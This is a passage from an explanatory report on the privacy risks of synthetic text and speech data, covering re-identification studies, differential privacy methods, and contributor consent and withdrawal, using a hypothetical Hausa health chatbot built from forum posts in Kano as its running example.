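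These success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against people who try to stay anonymous, because the Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts. Researchers have also tried to identify people who expected anonymity, using 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published in 2025 after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li identified six of 24 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33. Scientists are easy to identify because their publications describe the same projects as their interviews. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 people and found 43 matches that they could verify, or 3.4%.

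Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these identities, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on web pages about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, and they removed direct identifiers. The best attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training. The test is unusually direct evidence about synthetic data because the interviews were generated text, with the web pages as seeds. But the model that wrote them was told to work personal details into the conversation, and everyone in the test had a public profile.

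### Measuring what sanitised text still reveals

Some researchers measure how much a reader can still learn from a record, because checking whether names are gone is a poor measure of these risks. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, break each record into facts and assume that an attacker already knows three of them. The attacker picks the sanitised record that best fits those three. The researchers then use a model to judge how much of the original record's information the attacker can learn from it. Their records were real conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from American medical exam questions.

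| Version of the text | Information left in patient descriptions | Information left in chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 85% |
| Commercial tool for removing PII | 74% | 74% |
| Identifiers removed, then paraphrased | 67% | 62% |
| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned model | 48% | 17% |

The commercial tool removed little that the attacker would otherwise have found. The figures may overstate the harm, because a fact that is true of many patients, such as a normal temperature, can count as leaked even if the attacker picked the wrong record.

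To write each synthetic patient description, the generator received the exam question and answer that belonged to the original, which kept the output close to it. The generator had no such guidance for the synthetic chat logs, which revealed less but also matched the real logs' mix of topics less well. How much a synthetic text reveals seems to depend more on how closely it follows the original than on whether a model wrote it.

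Kim and colleagues use a stricter test for sanitised records. A record passes only if a model can't find any of the targeted details in the text, infer them from the rest or guess something close. A post that leaves out the word "diabetes" but mentions daily insulin would fail.

### Does paraphrasing break the link?

Paraphrasing makes identification harder, but it often keeps the combination of facts that points to a person. Wen and Li tested paraphrasing on 143 of their synthetic interviews, all with subjects that at least one attacker had already identified. Their results are averages over 12 model set-ups, some of them weak.

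| Treatment | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Personal details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Several of the strongest models still identified about two-thirds of the people after masking and paraphrasing. Adding false details protected people better, but some models discounted the contradictions as transcription errors.

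Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested several ways of anonymizing 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier search had linked to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again. They identified 26 to 40 speakers after ordinary redaction, 11 to 18 after a simple request to rewrite the text, and 23 to 33 after a more detailed request that also specified what to preserve. The best results came from a method that finds the identifying details in each interview and rewrites only those passages. With this method, the models identified zero to seven speakers, and the interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want, compared with 96% for redaction.

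The instruction to preserve content is a problem for synthetic data because developers usually want faithful rewrites, as Garg and colleagues did with their Reddit posts.

Suppose the Kano developer removes the patient's name and phone number but keeps the village, which has 2,000 residents, and the diagnosis, which affects one person in 2,000. Even if a generator completely rewords the post as a dialogue or translates it into English, only about one patient would fit both details. If the developer changes the village to "a village in Kano State", which has roughly 15 million people, about 7,500 patients fit. Training a health chatbot requires the diagnosis but rarely the village, so this change removes little useful information. It also protects the nurse, who may be the only one at the village clinic.

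The risk of identification also depends on how the dialogues are generated. If the developer asks for new dialogues based on several posts, the generator may combine one patient's village with another's diagnosis, so that the pair no longer points to either patient. But it may also copy both details from the same post. Dialogues based on invented profiles mostly avoid this risk.

### Dialect and voice

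The way someone writes or speaks can also identify them. Staab and colleagues found that regional expressions survived the commercial anonymiser and helped GPT-4 guess locations. Standard written Hausa is based on the Kano dialect, so a nurse from Sokoto, in the north-west, may stand out more than one from Kano. Rewriting every post in standard Hausa would hide the difference but also remove dialect forms that the developer may want the chatbot to understand.

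Writing style is a weaker clue to identity when there are many possible authors. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one method of recognising authors works well in small groups but quickly loses accuracy above 100 to 1,000 candidates. An online forum in a language with few speakers could have fewer regular writers than that.

Developers can use software to replace the speaker's voice in speech seeds. Researchers test this software by having an attacker judge whether two recordings come from the same person. They report the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. A rate of 0% means the attacker recognizes speakers perfectly, and 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing.

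*Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) found that a speaker's accent can survive anonymisation. A classifier recognised which of 13 English accents a speaker had in 57% of the original recordings. This fell to 28% with one anonymiser and to 8%, the level of chance, with another. Against an attacker who relied on the sound of the voice, the first anonymiser had an equal error rate of 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate fell to 32% against an attacker who used features such as rhythm and accent, which means speakers were easier to recognise.

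Bakari and colleagues warn that people with distinctive or minority accents may be easier to identify, but their results don't clearly show this. With the weaker system, English and Canadian accents remained the most recognisable, while Malaysian and Singaporean ones almost disappeared. The test covered only English and had only ten speakers per accent, so it can't show how well such software would protect Hausa speakers.

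Words can reveal who is speaking even if nothing of the voice remains. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (*Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, 2026) transcribed recordings and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts aloud. When an attacker tried to match audiobook recordings by speaker, the equal error rate was still only about 35%, where 50% is chance, because most readers had read different books with distinctive vocabularies. For spontaneous conversations, it was 43% to 46%. An attacker who links two recordings also needs a name for one of them, but many speakers have posted videos of themselves online that could provide it.

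One privacy score is not enough to choose an anonymiser. *Beyond EER* (2026) compared anonymisers on more than 22,000 speech segments each, and none came first on every measure.

### What an attacker needs

Developers can reply that attackers need outside information and a reason to make the effort. European law's test for anonymous data similarly depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* models an attack as a decision in which the attacker compares the likely gain with the cost.

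This reply is strongest for mass attacks on people with little about them online. If each attempt costs $1 to $4, as in the study by Lermen and colleagues, and 3.4% succeed, as with the real interviews, finding one person costs roughly $30 to $120. Few advertisers would pay that much for one forum user. The patient near Kano may not appear on any web page, so a search might find nothing.

The protection weakens as models improve, because nobody can recall a published dataset. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the 143 untreated interviews in the test by Wen and Li. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting, although part of the gap is because the older model was small and cheap. Telling models not to identify anyone lowered the average identification rate to 22%, but an attacker running an open model can leave that instruction out.

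However much a web search costs, a neighbour who knows about the illness can recognise the patient from the village and diagnosis, and may then learn something new from the dialogue, such as a pregnancy or an HIV test. Speakers of small languages may be safer from web searches because there is less about them online, but the people who can read their language are also more likely to know them.

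## Can synthetic data be made with a guarantee against leakage?

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. It adds randomness to the generation process so that no single record can change the output by more than a set amount, whatever an attacker knows or tries. However, that amount can be large, and the randomness makes the text worse, especially when there are few seeds. A developer can also avoid using anyone's records by generating text from population statistics or invented people, but the result is less authentic.

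### What the guarantee promises

Let *M* be the whole procedure that turns seeds into a synthetic dataset, and let *D* and *D′* be two collections of seeds that differ by one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

In the Kano case, *D* could be the 50,000 posts and *D′* the same posts without the nurse's. Any synthetic dataset the developer might produce must be almost equally likely whether or not she had posted.

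Epsilon (ε) limits how much her post can change the probability of any output. At ε = 1, her post can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 about 2,981 times. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases where that limit fails. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each of the 50,000 posts in full with a probability of 1 in 50,000 would satisfy the formula with δ = 1/50,000 and would expose one post on average. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1/*n*^1.1 as a typical δ for *n* records, which is about 1 in 148,000 here.

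When δ is zero, the formula limits how much anyone can learn about whether a record was used. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the nurse's post was among the seeds. Seeing the dialogues can multiply those odds by at most *e*^ε.

| ε | Highest probability the observer can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε values under 1 as strong and values under 10 as reasonable. The table shows worst cases, in which the attacker may know every other record, which is why 10 looks like no protection at all there. The guarantee also protects hard-to-guess details much better than it protects membership. Suppose that without the nurse's post, the chance that the dialogues contain her patient's name next to the right phone number is one in a billion. With the post, at ε = 8, the chance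 is at most about three in a million, plus δ.

### Protecting a record or a person

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record, which is one document in most studies of synthetic text. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that this gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. If the developer uses ε = 1 per post and the nurse wrote five posts, the limit for all five is ε = 5, and the observer's estimate in the example could rise from 1% to 60%. Protection is weaker still if the developer splits posts into paragraphs and applies ε to each one. A published ε therefore means little unless the developer states what it covers.

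The stronger option is to treat everything one user wrote as a single record. The developer then has to cap how many posts each user contributes or add more noise. Even this protects each account separately, and one person may have two accounts.

### Private fine-tuning

The developer can fine-tune a generator on the posts with a modified training procedure, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). It works with gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how to change each of the model's parameters to make a given text more probable. Each training step has five parts:

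1. Pick a random batch of posts.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each post.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* to length *C*.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* to every number in the total. The developer chooses σ.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

A post with a rare name in it tends to produce a large gradient. Clipping the gradient reduces the post's influence, and the added noise hides much of what remains. Software then combines the privacy loss from all the training steps into a final ε.

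The developer then prompts the model with a topic and saves the output. They can generate as many dialogues as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it covers anything computed from a protected result without going back to the original data.

### Private Evolution

In Private Evolution, the generator's parameters don't change and it never sees the posts. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) describes the method for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapts it to text under the name Aug-PE. The developer first asks the generator for a few thousand Hausa health posts, using a prompt with no private information. The developer then repeats these steps:

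1. Use an embedding model to turn every candidate and every real post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Give each real post one vote, which goes to the candidate closest to it in meaning.
3. Add random noise to the vote counts.
4. Keep the candidates with the most votes.
5. Have the generator rewrite each of these in several ways to make the next pool of candidates.

Removing a post takes away only one vote, so moderate noise can hide whether the post was included. The generator can't copy the patient's phone number from the post, because it receives only a noisy selection of its own texts. The developer can therefore use another company's model without sending it any posts.

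The method depends on the quality of the first candidates. *MAPLE* (2026) explains that if few of them resemble the private data, the developer needs more rounds, and each round weakens the privacy guarantee. If a generator writes stilted Hausa, voting can only identify the least stilted candidates. Ponomareva and colleagues add that writing good prompts requires knowing what the private texts are like, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to read them.

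### Private prediction

Private prediction puts the real posts into prompts but protects each token as the generator writes it. The program runs many prompts in parallel, each with different posts, and asks all of them for a similar text. Each prompt *i* gives every possible next token a score. The program limits each score to the range from −*c* to *c* and adds them up:

total score of a token = Σ clip(score from prompt *i*, −*c*, *c*).

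*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes a version that draws the next token at random, favouring tokens with high totals across the prompts, then adds it to every prompt and repeats. If only one prompt contains the patient's name, the other prompts will usually outweigh it.

Some earlier methods added explicit noise to the scores. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) instead relies on the randomness of sampling each token. When a model that has seen no private data makes very similar predictions, the method takes the next token from that model. The paper reports generating hundreds of times as much text as an earlier method, with a comparable guarantee. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) groups similar seeds so that the prompts lead to similar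 predictions more often and the output represents the originals better.

Privacy loss still rises with every token. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private records yield about 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10, so the 50,000 Kano posts would yield roughly 1,250. The same sentence causes more privacy loss in a language whose words split into more tokens.

| | Private fine-tuning | Private Evolution | Private prediction |
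|---|---|---|---|
| Where the randomness enters | Training updates | Vote counts | Choice of each token |
| Access to the model | Its parameters | Its written output | Its scores for each token |
| Amount of text | Unlimited | Up to about the size of the private dataset | About 25 texts per 1,000 records |
| Best suited to | More than 10,000 records | Fewer than 5,000 records, or ε below 1 | Quick trials with short texts |

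The recommendations in the table come from Ponomareva and colleagues, who work mostly at Google.

### How useful is the protected text?

*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on nine English datasets from medicine, finance and law. The datasets had 620 to 10,301 records each, and the tests used ε between 0.5 and 4. It trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. Two of the medical datasets are fairly close to the Kano case: 5,102 social media posts about drug side effects, and 4,971 hospital discharge summaries. The generator for these results was a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

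| What the classifier trained on | Score on posts | Score on discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Text from ordinary fine-tuning | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| Text from private fine-tuning, ε = 4 | 40.5 | 63.5 |
| Text from Aug-PE, ε = 4 | 56.8 | 64.9 |
| Nothing (always guesses the commonest label) | 41.8 | 52.5 |

All scores are F1 out of 100. On the posts, private fine-tuning did no better than guessing, while Aug-PE scored about 40% of the way from guessing to real data. No method was best on every dataset. The best result on any dataset was 76% of the way from guessing to real data, but on a set of asylum decisions no method did significantly better than guessing.

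The protected text also resembled the originals much less. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two samples of real financial news scored 0.99. Text from an ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 0.90, and text from a privately fine-tuned model scored 0.01. Raising ε from 0.5 to 4 often made little difference, and using a model with 8 billion parameters made little difference either. All of these generators are small by current standards, so a developer today might get better results.

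They may also overstate it. Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the drug posts also appear in a public web collection similar to Llama's training data, so the generator may have been trained on some of the "private" posts. Output was more realistic for datasets with greater overlap. Quality was worse for text unlike anything in the generator's training data, so it may also be worse for Hausa.

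Newer methods try to incur the privacy loss only once. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (October 2026) protects the embeddings of the private texts and then steers a diffusion language model towards them. Such a model writes a passage by repeatedly filling in and revising blanks. On two datasets, the method did better than private fine-tuning and Private Evolution, and was much faster than Private Evolution.

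### Why small collections suffer most

The noise has to be large enough to hide one record, and one record can have as much effect on a total in a small collection as in a large one. Suppose the developer wants to publish how many posts mention sickle-cell disease, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 in 100,000. A standard formula gives the noise a standard deviation of

√(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε ≈ 9.7.

If 1% of the 50,000 posts mention the disease, the published count will be about 500, give or take 10. At the same rate, the true count in a collection of 500 posts is 5, and noise of the same size makes it impossible to tell whether anyone mentioned the disease.

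Fine-tuning is harder than counting because it adds noise to a very large number of parameters at every step. Large batches reduce the effect of the noise, but in a small collection they use each post more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Many Hausa datasets are too small for this. The standard one for recognising names has well under 10,000 records, the size at which Ponomareva and colleagues begin to prefer fine-tuning.

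Protecting each person, rather than each post, makes the shortage worse. If 2,000 nurses wrote the 50,000 posts, the developer has only 2,000 units to work with, one per nurse. Studies of this user-level protection commonly use around 100,000 users, according to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023).

A better algorithm can't remove this problem entirely, because the guarantee is meant to hide whatever only a few records contain. Rare illnesses and minority dialect forms are likely to disappear from the synthetic data first, even if they are what the developer most wanted the chatbot to learn.

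### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the data to which the developer applies it. Almost all of these methods start from a model that another company trained on web text without such protection. In *Position* (2022), Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini write that private fine-tuning gives "absolutely no privacy" to people in that earlier training data. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) adds that the guarantee also fails for someone whose record is in both the earlier data and the fine-tuning data. This could easily happen in the Kano case. If the forum is public, the generator may have memorised the patient's phone number before the developer began, and noise added later won't remove it.

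*When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* (Maurya and Priyanshu, 2025), presented at PEPR, a USENIX privacy engineering conference, describes synthetic financial text that showed worrying leaks even though it was generated with ε below 10. The text was based on public filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Maurya and Priyanshu leave open whether the details came from the training data or whether fine-tuning had undone privacy controls in the original model. The second explanation is plausible, because Zhang and Mireshghallah found that further training on harmless facts made memorised email addresses easier to extract. The leaks need not have broken the guarantee, since an ε just under 10 permits a good deal of leakage. The case shows that an acceptable-looking ε is not enough to call a dataset safe, but it can't show how common such leaks are.

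Facts that several people mention get weaker protection too. If five nurses discuss the same patient, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each nurse becomes ε = 5 for the patient. To protect each patient fully, the developer would have to label every post with everyone it concerns, and Ponomareva and colleagues say real datasets essentially never have such labels. The stated ε therefore usually understates the privacy risk to people whom others write about.

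Differential privacy also does not prevent harm to a group, because it preserves patterns that many records share. If hundreds of posts link one village with HIV, the dialogues may too. Everyone who lives there could face the stigma, including people no post mentions, and removing any one post would not have prevented it.

Finally, the guarantee depends on correct software. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research that found mistakes in several implementations of one private generation method. These implementations leaked more than their stated ε allowed. A canary audit can reveal such mistakes.

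Audit results also need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues attacked unusual records and found that at ε = 0.5, some attacks did better than the formula allows over narrow ranges of the false-positive rate. They suggest the generator's earlier exposure to the records may be partly responsible. But the generator had the same earlier training whether or not the researchers included a record, so that exposure alone can't push an attack past the limit. With only 100 trials per setting, chance is a more likely explanation, though a software error is also possible.

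### Starting from statistics or invented people

A developer can avoid using the forum posts by inventing the patients. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a common procedure. A program draws an age, sex, education, occupation, region and income from census data, keeping each combination as common as it is in the population. A language model then expands each outline into a detailed fictitious person.

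Tools for this already work in several languages. In the Nvidia software that Greco and colleagues describe, users specify how common each characteristic should be, and the program draws values accordingly and inserts them into the generator's prompts. Nvidia's census-based personas include a Japanese collection. For the Kano chatbot, a developer could combine Nigerian census tables with health surveys and ask for dialogues in Hausa, without using any forum posts that could leak. If the developer counted the diagnoses in the posts to get realistic proportions, they would need to add noise to those counts, as in the sickle-cell example.

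The invented people may still be unconvincing, particularly if a developer adapts them from English. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, took 12 clinically validated English descriptions of people with different levels of depression and changed only the nationality and language, keeping details such as the life history. GPT-4o-mini, playing a therapist, then interviewed each invented patient in English, Mandarin, Bengali or Hindi, which gave 60 conversations per language. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed.

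All five judges did best in English. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two strongest, was right 95% of the time in English, 92% in Bengali, 88% in Hindi and 86% in Mandarin. Llama3-8B fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, which is no better than guessing. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language may not be enough to keep the symptoms consistent.

A judge can score poorly either because the conversations portray the symptoms badly or because it reads the language badly. Judges' scores differed widely on the same Bengali conversations, which suggests that much of the decline came from the judges. GPT-4o-mini's drop from English to Mandarin was only six pairs out of the 66 in each language, so there is only modest evidence that the conversations themselves were worse. But a developer who uses a small model to check Hausa dialogues could have the same trouble noticing bad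 ones.

Even good statistics give a generator little information about how people talk. Census tables don't show how a nurse in Kano mixes Hausa with English drug names, or which symptoms patients are too embarrassed to name. A few real examples can make generated text noticeably more useful, as Anikina and colleagues found for Welsh and Swahili. *Synthia* uses real social media posts to avoid the inconsistent life stories and demographic bias of purely invented personas, but this brings back the risk to the people who wrote the posts.

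A developer could instead pay Hausa-speaking nurses to write or correct dialogues about invented patients. This would supply realistic language without copying anyone's medical history, although the nurses would be contributors themselves.

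## What must contributors agree to, and can they withdraw?

Consent is usually considered valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and revocable. These conditions come from research ethics, and many data-protection laws contain similar ones. Synthetic data makes the conditions harder to meet, because contributors must agree before anyone knows what a generator will write from their words or who will use the result. They can usually withdraw a text before a developer trains a model on it. After that, the only dependable way to remove the text's influence is to retrain the model without it.

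### Four conditions for consent

Suppose the Kano developer asks the nurse for permission to use her forum posts as seeds. Her consent is freely given if she can refuse without losing anything she depends on. She can easily refuse a stranger, but it is harder to refuse the hospital that employs her.

A contributor's consent is informed if she understands what the developer will do and what could go wrong. The developer can explain that a model will write new dialogues from her posts, that some may repeat her personal details, and that another company may run the model. But if the developer publishes the dialogues, nobody can tell her who will use them; an insurance company might train a model on them, for example.

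Specific consent covers stated purposes. If each post led to about 300 texts, as in NTT DATA's legal dataset, the 50,000 posts would produce 15 million dialogues. The nurse can't review every dialogue generated from her posts, so she can approve only a method and a purpose. "AI development" is too vague a purpose because it covers almost anything. The developer could ask separately for permission to train the chatbot, generate new text and publish that text, then ask again before any new use.

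Revocable consent means that a contributor can change her mind and the developer will stop using her posts. Deleting the posts is not enough, because the synthetic dialogues based on them remain.

### Why the nurse can't agree for her patient

Even if the nurse agrees to everything, her consent covers only her own words and what they reveal about her. Only the patient can agree to the use of their diagnosis, and they may not know the post exists. The nurse could ask, but a patient who depends on her for treatment may not feel free to refuse.

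Chatbot companies also receive information about people who may not have consented, such as a user's relatives or colleagues. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to respect others' rights and to ask permission before recording someone in a live chat. Google's legal ground for processing what users supply about other people is legitimate interest, which doesn't require those people's consent.

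Someone who has never used a chatbot can still object to a company's use of their data under laws such as the GDPR. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, accepts such requests but says it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data. It asks people who complain about an answer from Claude for details such as the prompt and a screenshot, so the Kano patient would need to know about a leak before reporting it.

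A developer who asks contributors to invent patients should still check the submissions, especially recordings of spontaneous speech, because someone talking freely about health is likely to mention a real person.

### What speakers in Kenya and Bangladesh agreed to

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that recorded about 3,000 hours of speech from roughly 4,700 people in five Kenyan languages. Staff briefed the speakers and answered questions. Speakers then had to read and agree to the terms before they could create a profile in the recording app. The explanations covered how the project would use and store the recordings and what rights participants had. The project used phone and ID numbers only for payment.

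The recordings are available under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially. The publisher can't revoke the licence for people who follow its terms. Users must fill in a request form, and a disclaimer prohibits using the recordings for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation. Wanzare and colleagues expect developers to build speech generators with the data, but they mention neither generated speech nor a way to withdraw when they describe the consent process. The briefing on participants' rights may have covered withdrawal, but speakers who withdrew could not take back copies that others had already downloaded.

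The researchers call the recordings anonymised because numbers replace the speakers' names. "Pseudonymised" would be more accurate, since people can recognise a voice. A speaker told that the recordings are anonymous could underestimate the risk of being identified.

About 160 hours of the unscripted speech are about healthcare, and some speakers may have talked about relatives. Validators noted why they rejected recordings, and 99.9% of rejections were for poor audio quality. None of the listed reasons concerns private information about other people.

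*Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government project in Bangladesh that involved communities more closely. The project documented 42 language varieties, many with little or no written tradition. The team held meetings in eight regions to explain the project before recording anyone, obtained informed consent from every speaker, and later showed each community the finished dataset for approval. Community approval matters for languages as well as individuals, but it can't replace a speaker's own consent.

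Every entry in the Bangladeshi dataset has a field for the speaker's name, and the public can use the dataset without restrictions. Some speakers may want the credit. For others, a pseudonym would do little to hide their identity, because Rengmitcha has only about six remaining speakers, all over 60, and the dataset includes only one Gurkhali speaker. Most of the material consists of translations of set words and sentences, which limits what it reveals about the speakers' lives.

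Rashid says future phases should address community control and the right to withdraw data. But the website opened in July 2025, so the recordings were public before the project had settled how speakers could remove theirs.

### Pay, literacy and pressure

The Kenyan project paid speakers 2,000 shillings (about US$16) per hour of approved recordings, which is above the minimum wage. About 28% of the speakers were unemployed and another 26% were students. People who need the money have a strong reason to accept terms they dislike, particularly if they must accept all of them or leave. Fair pay doesn't invalidate their consent, and asking people with little money to work for nothing would be worse. A project could reduce the pressure by paying the same amount to speakers who allow their recordings to be used for speech recognition but not for voice generation.

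Recruitment can also make it hard to refuse. The Kenyan project often asked respected community figures to invite speakers. For languages such as Maasai and Somali, it paid coordinators 700 shillings for each recruit who completed an hour of approved speech. Wanzare and colleagues found that local recruiters were critical for building trust. Many participants were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, so they evidently felt able to question the project. Still, refusing a community leader can be harder than refusing a stranger, and a coordinator who earns money for each recruit has little reason to emphasize the risks.

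Written terms suited most of these speakers, 64% of whom had tertiary education. They would suit far fewer people in a village where many adults can't read. Even people who read well may not understand terms in a second language, or a literal translation of "synthetic data". A project could play a recorded explanation in the speaker's own language, with an example of a real sentence and three generated versions of it. Staff could then ask the speaker to explain in their own words what will happen to the recording they contribute.

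### What chatbot users agree to

Chatbot users usually accept terms without any briefing. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that sharing data for training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic previously trained Claude on users' chats only if they opted in. In August 2025 it switched to using chats unless users opted out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a note from a group that tracks changes to terms of service.

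Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. A required choice is better than a default that goes unnoticed, although people in a hurry may accept whatever is already selected.

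The companies' help pages from 2026 also show that opting out has limits:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that controls training | "Improve the model for everyone" | Model improvement setting | "Keep Activity" |
| Effect on earlier chats | Opting out covers new conversations | Not used in future training, but they stay in models already trained and in training already under way | Chats that human reviewers have seen remain for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
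| Possible uses after opting out | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; some sessions for sensitive security work | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; chats flagged for safety | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; creation of anonymised data |

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and *Is my data used for model training?* provide the details for Claude, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains the limit on new conversations. All three companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from ordinary training. OpenAI and Anthropic treat business customers separately, and OpenAI doesn't train on those customers' data by default.

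Google says Gemini's activity settings don't control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Users who turn off training on their chats can therefore still contribute to a dataset derived from them. More generally, a purpose such as "improving models" is broad enough to include generating synthetic text, and users have no obvious way to find out whether a company has used their chats as seeds.

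Some researchers ask for consent more directly. For the public dataset *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their explicit agreement to share their conversations. The people those users wrote about had not agreed to this.

### What website owners say about scraping

People whose text is scraped are usually not asked for permission. The closest they come to giving or refusing it is a notice on the page or a rule on the website. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for such notices and rules in CommonPool, the web image collection in which Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés.

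An estimated 122 million English samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata. The 50 web domains that supplied the most samples account for about 45% of the English samples. Of the samples from these domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs, known as crawlers, which pages they may visit. Of the samples from sites that named OpenAI's crawler in this file, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. Of the samples from sites with a general rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites where that rule was a complete ban. Many owners apparently accept search engines but object to AI companies.

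These objections often have no effect on CommonPool. Its makers published links to the images, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the images again, normally with a tool that doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler. The links came from the web archive Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. Even so, about 314,000 samples in the smallest English version came from sites that barred Common Crawl's own crawler. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages, which would mean that the downloads continued after the owners withdrew permission.

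The figures don't show how many authors object, because a copyright notice asserts ownership and doesn't mention training. Many of the links also lead to companies that store images for other websites, so the terms the researchers read may not be those of the site that displayed the picture.

Whoever runs a site sets its robots.txt rules. The nurse in Kano can't edit her forum's file, so if the forum permits scraping, neither she nor her patient has agreed to it.

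### Removing a text and everything generated from it

Suppose the nurse did consent and now wants to withdraw one post. The developer first has to find it in the seed set, which requires a record of who wrote each text. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes software that keeps such records while a developer prepares training data. In a test with 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor had worked on the sources of 99. Without the software, the developer would have had to delete all 10,000 to remove that contributor's work.

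The software can't add this information to an existing dataset, so a developer needs it from the start. It also can't separate authors who worked on the same page. In the Kano case, deleting a discussion because of the nurse's post would remove other people's replies too.

Keeping these records creates its own privacy risk, because they link each text to a person. Xue suggests replacing names with codes and storing the key to the codes separately in encrypted form. Destroying the key would protect contributors better against a data breach, but then nobody could find their texts if they withdrew. Google, for example, disconnects reviewed chats from users' accounts to protect privacy, and says this is why the chats remain when a user deletes their activity.

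The developer must next find the dialogues that came from the post. Xue's software records only the direct link between a source and the final text, not the stages in between. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents' stored memories, which a developer could apply to synthetic data. Under this rule, everything in the model's prompt counts as a parent of the text it writes. If the prompt contained five posts and any one of them is withdrawn, the developer deletes the dialogue and anything generated from it.

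The paper proves that the remaining texts are independent of the withdrawn one if the sources are independent of each other. The sources aren't independent if another nurse wrote about the same patient, and the patient's details can then survive in dialogues based on the other nurse's post. The proof also treats the model's parameters as fixed, so it doesn't cover a post that the model has memorised.

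This rule can require a lot of deletion. Suppose each prompt contains five of the 50,000 posts, chosen at random. One dialogue in 10,000 then descends from the nurse's post. If the developer generates a second round from random sets of ten dialogues, and continues in this way, the share changes from *f* in one round to

1 − (1 − *f*)^10

in the next. It is 0.1% in the second round, 1% in the third, almost 10% in the fourth and 63% in the fifth. The developer could limit the damage by always going back to the original posts.

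*Forget the Lineage* also tests a looser rule that counts only the three prompt texts closest in meaning to the output. This rule would keep more dialogues, but could miss one containing a phone number copied from a post on a different subject.

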